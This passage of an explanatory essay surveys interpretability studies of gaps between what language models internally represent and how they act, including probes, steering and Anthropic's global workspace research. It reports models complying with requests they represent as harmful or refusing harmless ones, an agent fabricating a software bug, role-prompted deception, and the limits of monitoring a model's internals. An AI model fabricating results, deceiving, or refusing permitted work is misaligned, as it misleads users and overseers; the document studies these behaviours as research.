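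Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat every external method for every model and type of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

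This limits how much a repair can help. When the researchers picked whichever of the 1,000 attempts the probe scored highest, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if they had added the correct answer to the attempts whenever it was missing.

The probe read activations from after the model had seen the question and a candidate answer together. The candidate is a cue, like the lists in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, so these results don't show that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the activations when Gemma was about to write "BMW". In Elga and Rayo's terms, the table has one row for judging a suggested answer and another for producing one. The probe also beat the model's own "True" judgements, which is better evidence for hidden knowledge because the model had the same cue when it made them. Even there, the probe had an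 advantage, because it had learned from labelled examples to recognise correct answers from this model's activations.

### Choosing the wrong option

In a multiple-choice question, the right answer is already in the prompt, and the model only has to pick it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the activation just before the model picks. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. The researchers measured the gap by how often the knowledge probe and the model picked the same option, and by how much their probabilities for the options differed.

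The gap was large on some subjects and almost absent on others. Across three sets of questions on science and medicine, the knowledge probe was within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of both main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA it was about 20 points more accurate than either. These are Llama's results on three tests where the two differed:

| Test | Model's choices | Knowledge probe | Model after repair |
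|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| BBQ, questions about age | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

The repair changes the activation as the model answers. If $k$ is the list of scores that the knowledge probe gives the options, $p$ is the prediction probe's list, and $W$ holds the prediction probe's weights, the new activation is

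$$h'=h+W(W^\top W)^{-1}(k-p)$$

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction scores equal the knowledge scores. If two options have knowledge scores of 2 and −1 and prediction scores of −1 and 2, the change makes the prediction scores 2 and −1, and later layers will then tend to produce the first option. Park and colleagues strengthened the change in some tests and applied it at up to six layers. It worked less well on Qwen2.5 7B, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 58.8 to 64.1 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for the probe.

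The repair shows that the model would often choose correctly if the knowledge probe's verdict reached the direction that guides its choice. It doesn't show that the model had formed this verdict, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same test. For example, in BBQ, a test for social bias, the correct option is "undetermined" for about half of the questions. Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27 per cent of cases, while the probe chose it in 38 to 51 per cent. A probe trained on BBQ can learn that "undetermined" is often right, but Llama was not given this information. Some of the gap may therefore come from Llama's tendency to give definite answers, much like the small Qwen model's tendency to say yes.

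On arithmetic word problems, the models seem not to have computed most of the answers by the time they had to pick an option. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 47.8 per cent of the time, and the probe identified the correct answer only 50.3 per cent of the time. The same model solved 91.6 per cent of the problems when it could write its answer freely.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a much larger gap. It tested whether Qwen2.5 7B detected hazards in physician-written medical cases. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers identified 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper subtracts these figures to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but they aren't directly comparable because an AUC isn't a detection rate. Some of the gap may come from a badly placed cut-off, as in Villuri and colleagues' logic test, though the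 paper concludes that methods that act on the model's internals could not correct its errors.

### Deciding when to use a calculator

An assistant with a calculator has to decide when to use it. Most earlier studies of this decision relied on people or another model to label which questions needed a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define need separately for each model. The model attempts each question ten times without tools, and it counts as needing a tool for that question if any attempt is wrong.

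They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems, such as 867 × 671, with a calculator available, and the TruthfulQA questions with a search tool. The table shows how often each model's behaviour failed to match its need, as a percentage of all questions:

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total | Factual questions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
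| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 | 32.8 |

Some models used tools too much and others too little, and for some models this changed between subjects. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator, but its more common error with search was failing to search when it needed to.

The definition of need is strict, because a model counts as needing the calculator unless it gets a problem right on all ten attempts. If it gets the problem right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it gets all ten right with probability $p^{10}$, which is about 0.60 for $p=0.95$. The model would therefore count as needing the calculator about 40 per cent of the time on problems it nearly always solves, so some of the mismatches are reasonable decisions to answer directly. Changing the number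 of attempts made a moderate difference. On average, the models counted as needing the calculator for 26.2 per cent of problems with five attempts and 34.7 per cent with fifteen.

Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict need and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. The need probe worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions, while the action probe worked well on both. For two of the models, they compared the actual need on each question with the need probe's prediction at the last layer and the model's action. In by far the most common error, the probe's prediction was correct but the model took the wrong action. In many of these cases, the probe made its prediction with near certainty.

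Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise what they can't do but fail to act on it. Their evidence for the recognition is weaker than their evidence for the failure to act. They trained the need probe to match the models' actual needs, so whenever the probe is right and the model acts wrongly, their method counts the error as a failure to act on something the model recognised. The probe may also have picked up the length of the expressions or the size of the numbers, rather than any assessment the model made of its own ability. Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest that need is easier to read in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the text of the problem.

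Steering along the action probe's direction corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of the wrong decisions, so this direction does affect tool calls. The researchers didn't steer along the need probe's direction, arguing that no output faithfully reveals what a model has concluded about its needs. But it would have been useful to measure whether such steering changed the tool calls. If strengthening the need signal made the model call the tool more often, the model would be using that signal. If even large changes to the signal made no difference, the case that the model holds this information without using it would be much stronger.

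The model alone apparently used the need signal badly, but the signal was useful once other software acted on it. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted that one was needed and blocked it whenever the probe didn't. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent.

The models were poor at reporting whether they needed a tool. When Cheng and colleagues asked them before they acted, Llama 3.1 8B answered no for every factual question. In most tests, the models then acted in line with their answers. Qwen3-8B's answers and actions disagreed on only 2.1 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but asking the question changed what it did on 49.3 per cent of them.

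### What a right angle between probes shows

Cheng and colleagues also compared the directions that their two probes read, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was close to zero in the late layers, just before the model acts. In the last layer of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Park and colleagues found something similar in multiple-choice questions. The average angle between the directions for knowledge and prediction rose from between 60 and 80 degrees in the middle layers to nearly 90 in later layers.

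It is tempting to conclude that the need signal has no connection to the decision. But suppose that one entry of an activation, $n$, is +1 if the model needs a tool and −1 if it doesn't. At layer 20, an MLP reads $n$, adds the model's general readiness to use tools, $u$, and writes the result to a second entry:

$$a=n+u$$

The model calls the tool if $a$ is above zero. A probe that reads need from the first entry and a probe that reads the action from the second have a cosine of 0, but the need signal still determines whether the model calls the tool whenever $u$ is between −1 and 1.

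MLPs and attention heads often read one direction and write to another, so signals at right angles can easily be part of the same computation. Signals in the last layer have no later component to combine them, but an earlier one may already have done so. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly at right angles. In Park and colleagues' random comparison, the average angle was 88.7 degrees.

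The size of the angle may still be informative. Park and colleagues found that, across eight sets of questions, larger angles went with larger gaps in Llama (rank correlation 0.98). For Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.62, which could be due to chance. To find out whether the two signals are connected, researchers would have to change $n$ in an early layer and see whether $a$ changes in a later one.

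### Acting on a belief about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, intervened on the information itself. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The other two were a three-player version of poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know a secret word.

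Linear probes on the activations just before a move were more accurate than the models' reports about four of five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy and an opponent's card in poker. The reports were better only for the secret word, which the researchers had read from the activations by a cruder method. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the moves and payoffs in the prompt to test whether the probes were doing the inference themselves. The predictor did no better than chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, so the model had apparently computed some of what the probe read about the opponent's type. But the predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy. Estimating a strategy mostly requires counting the opponent's past moves, which a probe might do itself.

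Steering the model's activations towards a different belief about its opponent had a weak effect on its play. Sobotka and colleagues compared the steered play with the model's play against an opponent who really fitted that belief. In the simplest game, steering brought the two closer in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance.

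They then calculated how well the models could have done in the simplest game by always choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, given the decoded belief about the opponent's next move. This strategy would have had a higher expected payoff than the models' own play in about 95 per cent of games.

That figure includes very small gains. In one game, choosing B earns 9.6 if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B, while choosing A earns 4.2 and 4.4. Against an opponent who plays A 60 per cent of the time, B averages 8.92 and A averages 4.28. A model that chooses B with a probability of 0.9 can expect 8.46, so always choosing B counts as an improvement, even though the model already chooses B nearly every time. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance from random choices to the best possible play, and acting on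 the decoded belief would have captured 96.2 per cent of the remaining improvement. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they looked only at each model's most probable action.

Some of this loss has nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In the example, B is better whatever the opponent does. The payoffs in this experiment were random, so in half of all games one action is better against both of the opponent's moves, and a model can choose correctly without knowing anything about the opponent. Llama also favoured the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. The preference followed the letter when the researchers swapped the labels.

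Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably but did not reliably improve their payoffs. So lack of access to the belief was only part of the failure. The models still had to work out which action the belief favoured, and like Schwarz's chess player, they could have all the facts and choose badly.

Another possible explanation for the weak effect of steering is that the probe reads only one part of a richer representation that governs the model's play. Changing that part would then make little difference, and the model might be acting consistently on the full representation. Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would still be a gap between belief and action, because the model has an accurate estimate available when it chooses and doesn't fully use it. They note that any later component could read the estimate with its first operation. They add that the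 payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering, and that the models also played worse than their own stated beliefs would have allowed.

The reply depends on what they mean by a belief, which they define as an estimate that a linear probe can read from the activations at the moment of choice. They say explicitly that the model may not use this estimate. On that definition, the models clearly fail to make the most of their beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein would also require the model to rely on the representation. On their view, the richer representation that governs play would be the better candidate for a belief, even if it were less accurate. Even if a later component could read a direction, its weights may not do so. The models' stated beliefs are stronger evidence of a gap, because the models produced those estimates themselves.

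Another result suggests that Llama may sometimes choose its moves without using the representation that the probe reads. In one condition, the prompt described two possible opponents only by their payoffs, and probes had great difficulty telling which one the model faced. Llama still chose the best action in 94 per cent of these games, more often than when the opponent's type was easier for probes to read. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without first working out the opponent's type.

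### Registering harm and complying anyway

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that these models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Changing the harmfulness signal could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while changing the refusal signal tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgement about harm. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, and the paper also reports the reverse case, in which a model refuses a request it represents as harmless.

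Zhao and colleagues intervened on both signals, which is better evidence that the signals are separate than the angle between two probes. The separation can be appropriate, as when a model summarising a murder trial registers that the crime was harmful and still writes the summary. It becomes a fault when a request should be refused and the harm signal has too little effect on the decision. The order for dangerous synthetic DNA would be such a case, and a much more serious one than failing to use a calculator.

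A later study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), compared four models and found that they differ in what their refusals depend on. Refusal followed the harm signal in two, although only one of those results came from an intervention. In a third, it followed a broader signal about morality, and the results for the fourth were unclear. The paper also withdrew part of its causal evidence about the harm signal itself because an effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a better-controlled test. That left a result in Qwen2.5 14B as the main support.

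### Small open models and frontier systems

All these studies show that someone can read more from a model's activations than its behaviour reveals. Far fewer show that the information barely affects what the model does. Gekhman and colleagues didn't change the signal they found, and Cheng and colleagues changed only the signal for action. When Li and colleagues shifted activations towards truth, the answers changed a great deal. Sobotka and colleagues have the most direct evidence of a weak effect, but they may have changed only part of what mattered.

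The size of the gap also varies from model to model. Gekhman and colleagues' largest and smallest gaps came from models of about the same size. Park and colleagues found that the knowledge probe beat Qwen3 4B by 22 percentage points on TruthfulQA and Qwen3 14B by 14. Sobotka and colleagues saw no steady improvement across Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in what probes could read or what the models reported. Cheng and colleagues found the same angles close to 90 degrees in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they didn't repeat their analysis of where the errors arose.

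Reasoning before acting may matter more than size. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested two 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on tasks that required external tools. The share of cases in which the model judged its need for a tool correctly but acted wrongly exceeded the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly by 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and by 2.0 for the version that reasons first. When the model writes down its judgement, that judgement becomes part of its input, as with two-hop questions.

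Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because companies don't let outside researchers read the activations of their strongest ones. Sobotka and colleagues could test only the stated beliefs of closed models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly showed no preference for a particular letter. GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning and did well in games with two actions, where acting on its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent. The failures of small models on simple choices are therefore a poor guide to how often a stronger model will fail on the same choices, though a stronger model may still fail on slightly harder ones.

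## Information that one process uses and others cannot reach

A signal that barely affects one process may control another. The bank's payment model could use its fraud mark when it writes warnings to customers but not when it approves transfers. To detect this, researchers must change the same information during different tasks and compare the effects. The fullest comparison so far is in a study of Anthropic's Claude models that borrows its framework from a theory of the human brain.

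Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation, such as one that recognises faces and another that keeps the body upright. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. The person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it to control what they do. According to the theory, people are conscious only of what is in the workspace. Information outside it can still guide behaviour, but only through the processes that already have it.

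### Finding the words a model is ready to produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. They started with what the model can put into words, and searched for activation patterns that make it ready to produce a particular word, whether or not it then produces it.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects the words that follow. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the last layer's vector at that position or a later one. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final vector for a tiny change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts:

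$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ turns a final vector into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the most probable words. The logit lens, which Halawi and colleagues used, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so treats every layer as if it were the last.

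The averaging matters because an activation can lead to a word for reasons specific to one text. Suppose that, across 1,000 texts, pushing the activation in one direction raises the score for "fraud" by 3 in one text and by 0 in the rest, while pushing it in another direction raises the score by 1 in every text. The averages are 0.003 and 1, so the lens links "fraud" mainly to the second direction.

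Every word in the vocabulary has a direction of this kind at each layer. The J-space consists of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any activation has a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the J-space carried meaningful content starting a little over a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly held the next word.

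To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues swap one word's direction for another's. If an activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap leaves 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby" and changes nothing else. When they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space and the model answered "Soccer", but after the swap it answered "Rugby".

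### Breaking lines at the right width

A model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of the number of characters in each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet short passages of this kind and asked it to continue the passage, state the width of a line, or give the first letter of that number.

When Sonnet continued one of the passages, it broke the line at about the right column, so it must have had some information about the width. Yet no number appeared in the J-space at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the width, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of the width written as a word, it answered "F", for forty-six, and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never output one.

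They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. Both answers changed, but the line break stayed where it was. Results were much the same across eleven passages. An access table of the kind Elga and Rayo use for people would look like this, with a column added for the swap:

| Access condition | Information about the width | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
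| Continuing the passage | Enough to break the line near the right column | None |
| Stating the width | The number, for use in a report | "46" becomes "65" |
| Giving the first letter of the number | The number, for use in a further step | "F" becomes "S" |

The swap is weak evidence about the first row, because if the J-space contains no numbers, there is almost nothing to exchange and the line break could hardly have moved. The model placed the break correctly while the numbers were missing, which is better evidence, but only if the lens can detect numbers. In another experiment, swaps of small numbers often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these numbers in a form that doesn't match the directions for number words.

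The table also shows why it is risky to rely on asking a model afterwards what it knew. The question brings the width into the J-space, so a correct answer shows that the model can report the width when asked, but not that the width was available for report or reasoning while the model was breaking lines.

### Writing Spanish and reporting French

In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the model had to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all four tasks.

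The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question. Sonnet then called the passage French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted, although the swap should have made French seem to be the passage's main language. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every report and inference but hardly affected how Sonnet continued the passage or whether it detected the inserted sentence.

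This is stronger evidence of separate routes than the line-width result, because here the swap had something to change. The route for continuing the text may still involve the J-space. The swap did not change the passage itself, and the model could have picked up the language from there. The experiment does show that changing one piece of information can alter what a model reports and infers without affecting a practised activity.

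The payment model could fail in the same way. If training had made approvals as routine as continuing a Spanish sentence, "fraud" might be in the J-space, available to report and to use in reasoning about the recipient's other payments, while the approval depended on something else. Nobody has tested this on payments, but Gurnee and colleagues ran a fairly similar experiment. They asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had originally rejected.

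### Patients who respond to what they cannot report

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-width result with blindsight. People with this condition report seeing nothing in the damaged part of their visual field, but when asked to guess where an object is there, they do better than chance. Covert face recognition is similar. Some people who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face, even though they say they have no idea whose face it is, than when they see an unfamiliar one. Like D.F., who could post a card through a slot whose angle she couldn't describe, these patients respond to information they cannot report.

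Asking Claude about the width brings the number into its J-space, whereas asking people with blindsight about an object doesn't make them see it. In this respect, Claude is more like a person who walks downstairs without counting the steps but could count them if asked.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested a further test, which psychologists have also used with blindsight, in which the subject must give a response that goes against the automatic one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early layers of the J-space barely affected how well the model named France. But when the model had to name a different country, it failed about five times as often. So even within the J-space,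 two tasks that depended on the same fact differed in where they needed it.

### How much depends on the J-space

The J-space part of an activation is small, never accounting for more than 10 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's activations beyond what random directions would explain. To find out how much this part matters, Gurnee and colleagues first represented concepts without using the lens. For example, they took the model's average activation when someone asked about a given country and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each result into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did the same with the unstated middle step in two-hop questions, such as the spider in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

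| | Naming an item the model has thought of | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap counted as a success in naming if the new item became one of the model's five most probable answers, and in two-hop questions if the new answer became the most probable. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect came from changing the J-space in later layers.

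These figures may help explain some of the knowing-doing gaps that other researchers have found with probes. A probe's direction can lie mostly in the remainder, which carries a lot of information about a concept but has little effect on what the model reports or how it reasons. Steering along that direction would then have a weak effect, even if the model used the same concept elsewhere in the activation.

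One swap can also affect several kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the research, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps were less reliable in a larger test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

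Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify its sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the strongest removal, its score on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. It also did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions. Its performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

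Gurnee and colleagues describe the abilities that survived as automatic and most of the others as flexible. The division is sometimes unexpected. Sonnet could still pick a fact from a list of options but lost much of its ability to produce one, which looks more like Lucille's difficulty with "Gretl" than a failure of deliberate thought. Defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, as they suggest one could, would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The claim would then explain nothing, which was Norby's complaint about active fragments. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

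Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space content from one position to another. In one experiment, researchers injected a concept while the model was reading a question, told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked what it was. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. When the researchers switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads, the rate fell to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. Yet in ordinary text, switching off the top heads changed the model's most probable next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. Blocking a route between positions can therefore stop the model from reporting information while leaving most of its writing unchanged.

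### Training answers to a question nobody asks

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report, then training it to report something should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers then deleted the principles and trained Haiku to produce the same reflection. They never trained it on how to continue the tasks.

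In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one, Haiku had to write a progress report after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and created a fake one. A separate model scored each report from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, Haiku's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn larger fees. Its average score for deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

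After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before Haiku began its answer. Removing the directions for these words raised the trained model's score on the fake-bug test from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the untrained model at 0.25, so most of the improvement from training depended on them. The result on the other test was less clear because both models' scores rose, the trained model's from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

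Both tests measured honesty in what the model wrote. They show that training one kind of statement can improve another, but not that teaching the payment model to talk about fraud would stop it from approving fraudulent transfers. The language experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would, since a highly practised decision might not use the representations that the training changes.

### Two colours for one cup

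Sometimes a model holds two values for the same thing, and the question determines which one it uses. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied such statements in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* to find out whether the model stores each colour with a label for belief or reality and uses that label to answer, or selects the colour some other way.

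Researchers trained a method to find a few directions in the model's activations that controlled which colour it gave when asked about Anna's belief. When they copied the values along these directions from a sentence with another colour, the model answered with that colour. The same directions also controlled its answers about reality. In three models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, directions found using one kind of question had 87 to 95 per cent as much effect on answers to the other kind as on answers to the kind used to find them. These directions therefore seem to represent the colour, but not whether it is part of Anna's belief or of the world.

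The activation at the end of the question determined which stored colour the model used. Steele and colleagues took a sentence about someone's belief about a different object, in a third colour, and copied the part of its activation along one set of directions into the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the third colour, so the copied activation had changed which stored colour the model used without supplying a new one. A different set of directions switched answers from belief to reality, and neither set worked well for the opposite switch.

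They also checked that a model uses these directions when nothing is copied. When they removed the belief directions from OLMo-2, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 per cent to zero. However, the sentences in the study all followed a few templates, and one control test for the copying method failed on the Qwen models.

In one Qwen model, a linear probe on the activation at a colour word could tell whether that colour was Anna's belief or the truth, with perfect accuracy in nearly all layers. Yet the directions that controlled the colour in the answer did not determine whether the model answered with Anna's belief or the truth. The activations at the colour words contained all the information needed to answer correctly, but someone who looked only at them would not know which answer the model would give.

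This kind of routing could go wrong in the payment model. Suppose a record includes the customer's belief that the recipient is a charity and an investigator's finding that it is a front for fraud. The model might store both but base its decision on the customer's belief instead of the finding. It would then approve the transfer even though the finding was available to it. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether such stored values are the model's own beliefs.

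### A workspace or a set of useful representations

Anthropic invited three commentaries on Gurnee and colleagues' research and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They call the research a landmark because it gives scientists a testable version of the theory that spells out a mechanism. In their view, being conscious of information is just having it in the workspace. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, though it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

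Dehaene and Naccache also look for features of the brain's workspace that the J-space might lack. In people, a faint stimulus either enters the workspace suddenly or stays out. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by giving Sonnet mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers shifted gradually from one country to the other, but from about a third of the way through the model they jumped. The J-space also appears to hold more than the three or four items that people can usually keep in mind, though many of its 25 or so active directions belong to the same idea, and only about six words were present at a time when Sonnet read a list of unrelated words. The clearest difference is that the brain keeps information active through loops, whereas a transformer passes it through each layer only once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers,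 and the text that the model writes and then reads, may partly make up for this.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, researchers on AI consciousness, separate three claims. The weakest is that a model has a set of representations available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, by connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them. They find the evidence strong for the first claim but inconclusive for the second, because the lens picks out directions that affect later words and would tend to find influential ones even if each worked through a different mechanism. They also point out that nobody has yet shown how information enters the J-space.

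If the J-space is a stream whose contents all feed the same processes, finding "fraud" there would be good evidence that the payment model's approval process could use it too. If it is only a set of representations with different routes to the output, researchers would have to test whether "fraud" reaches the approval process. Gurnee and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since "Spanish" was in the J-space but had no measurable effect on the continuation. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether Claude has experiences, partly because experience might require a living body or features of the brain that the theory takes for granted.

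Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model internals at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. He and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has public weights. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests on translation and spelling mistakes worked well. The tests on arithmetic and planned rhymes failed, perhaps because the replication had errors or because the model was weaker than Claude.

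The result for two-hop questions was ambiguous. On Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suggests that the directions for pairs such as "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. It is hard to explain in this way why, in Sonnet, swaps of the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure to replicate the results on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and leave open whether small ones have a workspace.

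### What the lens can miss

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can name only concepts that have their own token. When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", and the reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 common words, many of them longer than one token, by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. When they used this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model said that the composer of *Swan Lake* was German. But the second lens sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the final answer too early.

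The lens also produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. For the sentences about Anna's cup, a list containing "blue", "red" and "believes" would not show which colour she believed the cup was. Similarly, if an engineer found "fraud" in the payment model's J-space, the model might have concluded that the transfer was fraudulent, or it might be representing the customer's fear of fraud or the bank's rule against it.

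Not finding "fraud" in the J-space would be even weaker evidence. Some of the model's workspace may lie outside the J-space, perhaps in early layers where the lens works poorly or in concepts that no single word expresses. Information can also affect what a model does without passing through any workspace, as the width of a line apparently does when the model breaks lines. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous model. If training had reinforced a harmful action often enough, the model might carry it out automatically, without using the workspace.

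## Modules, memory, tools and subcalls that hold information separately

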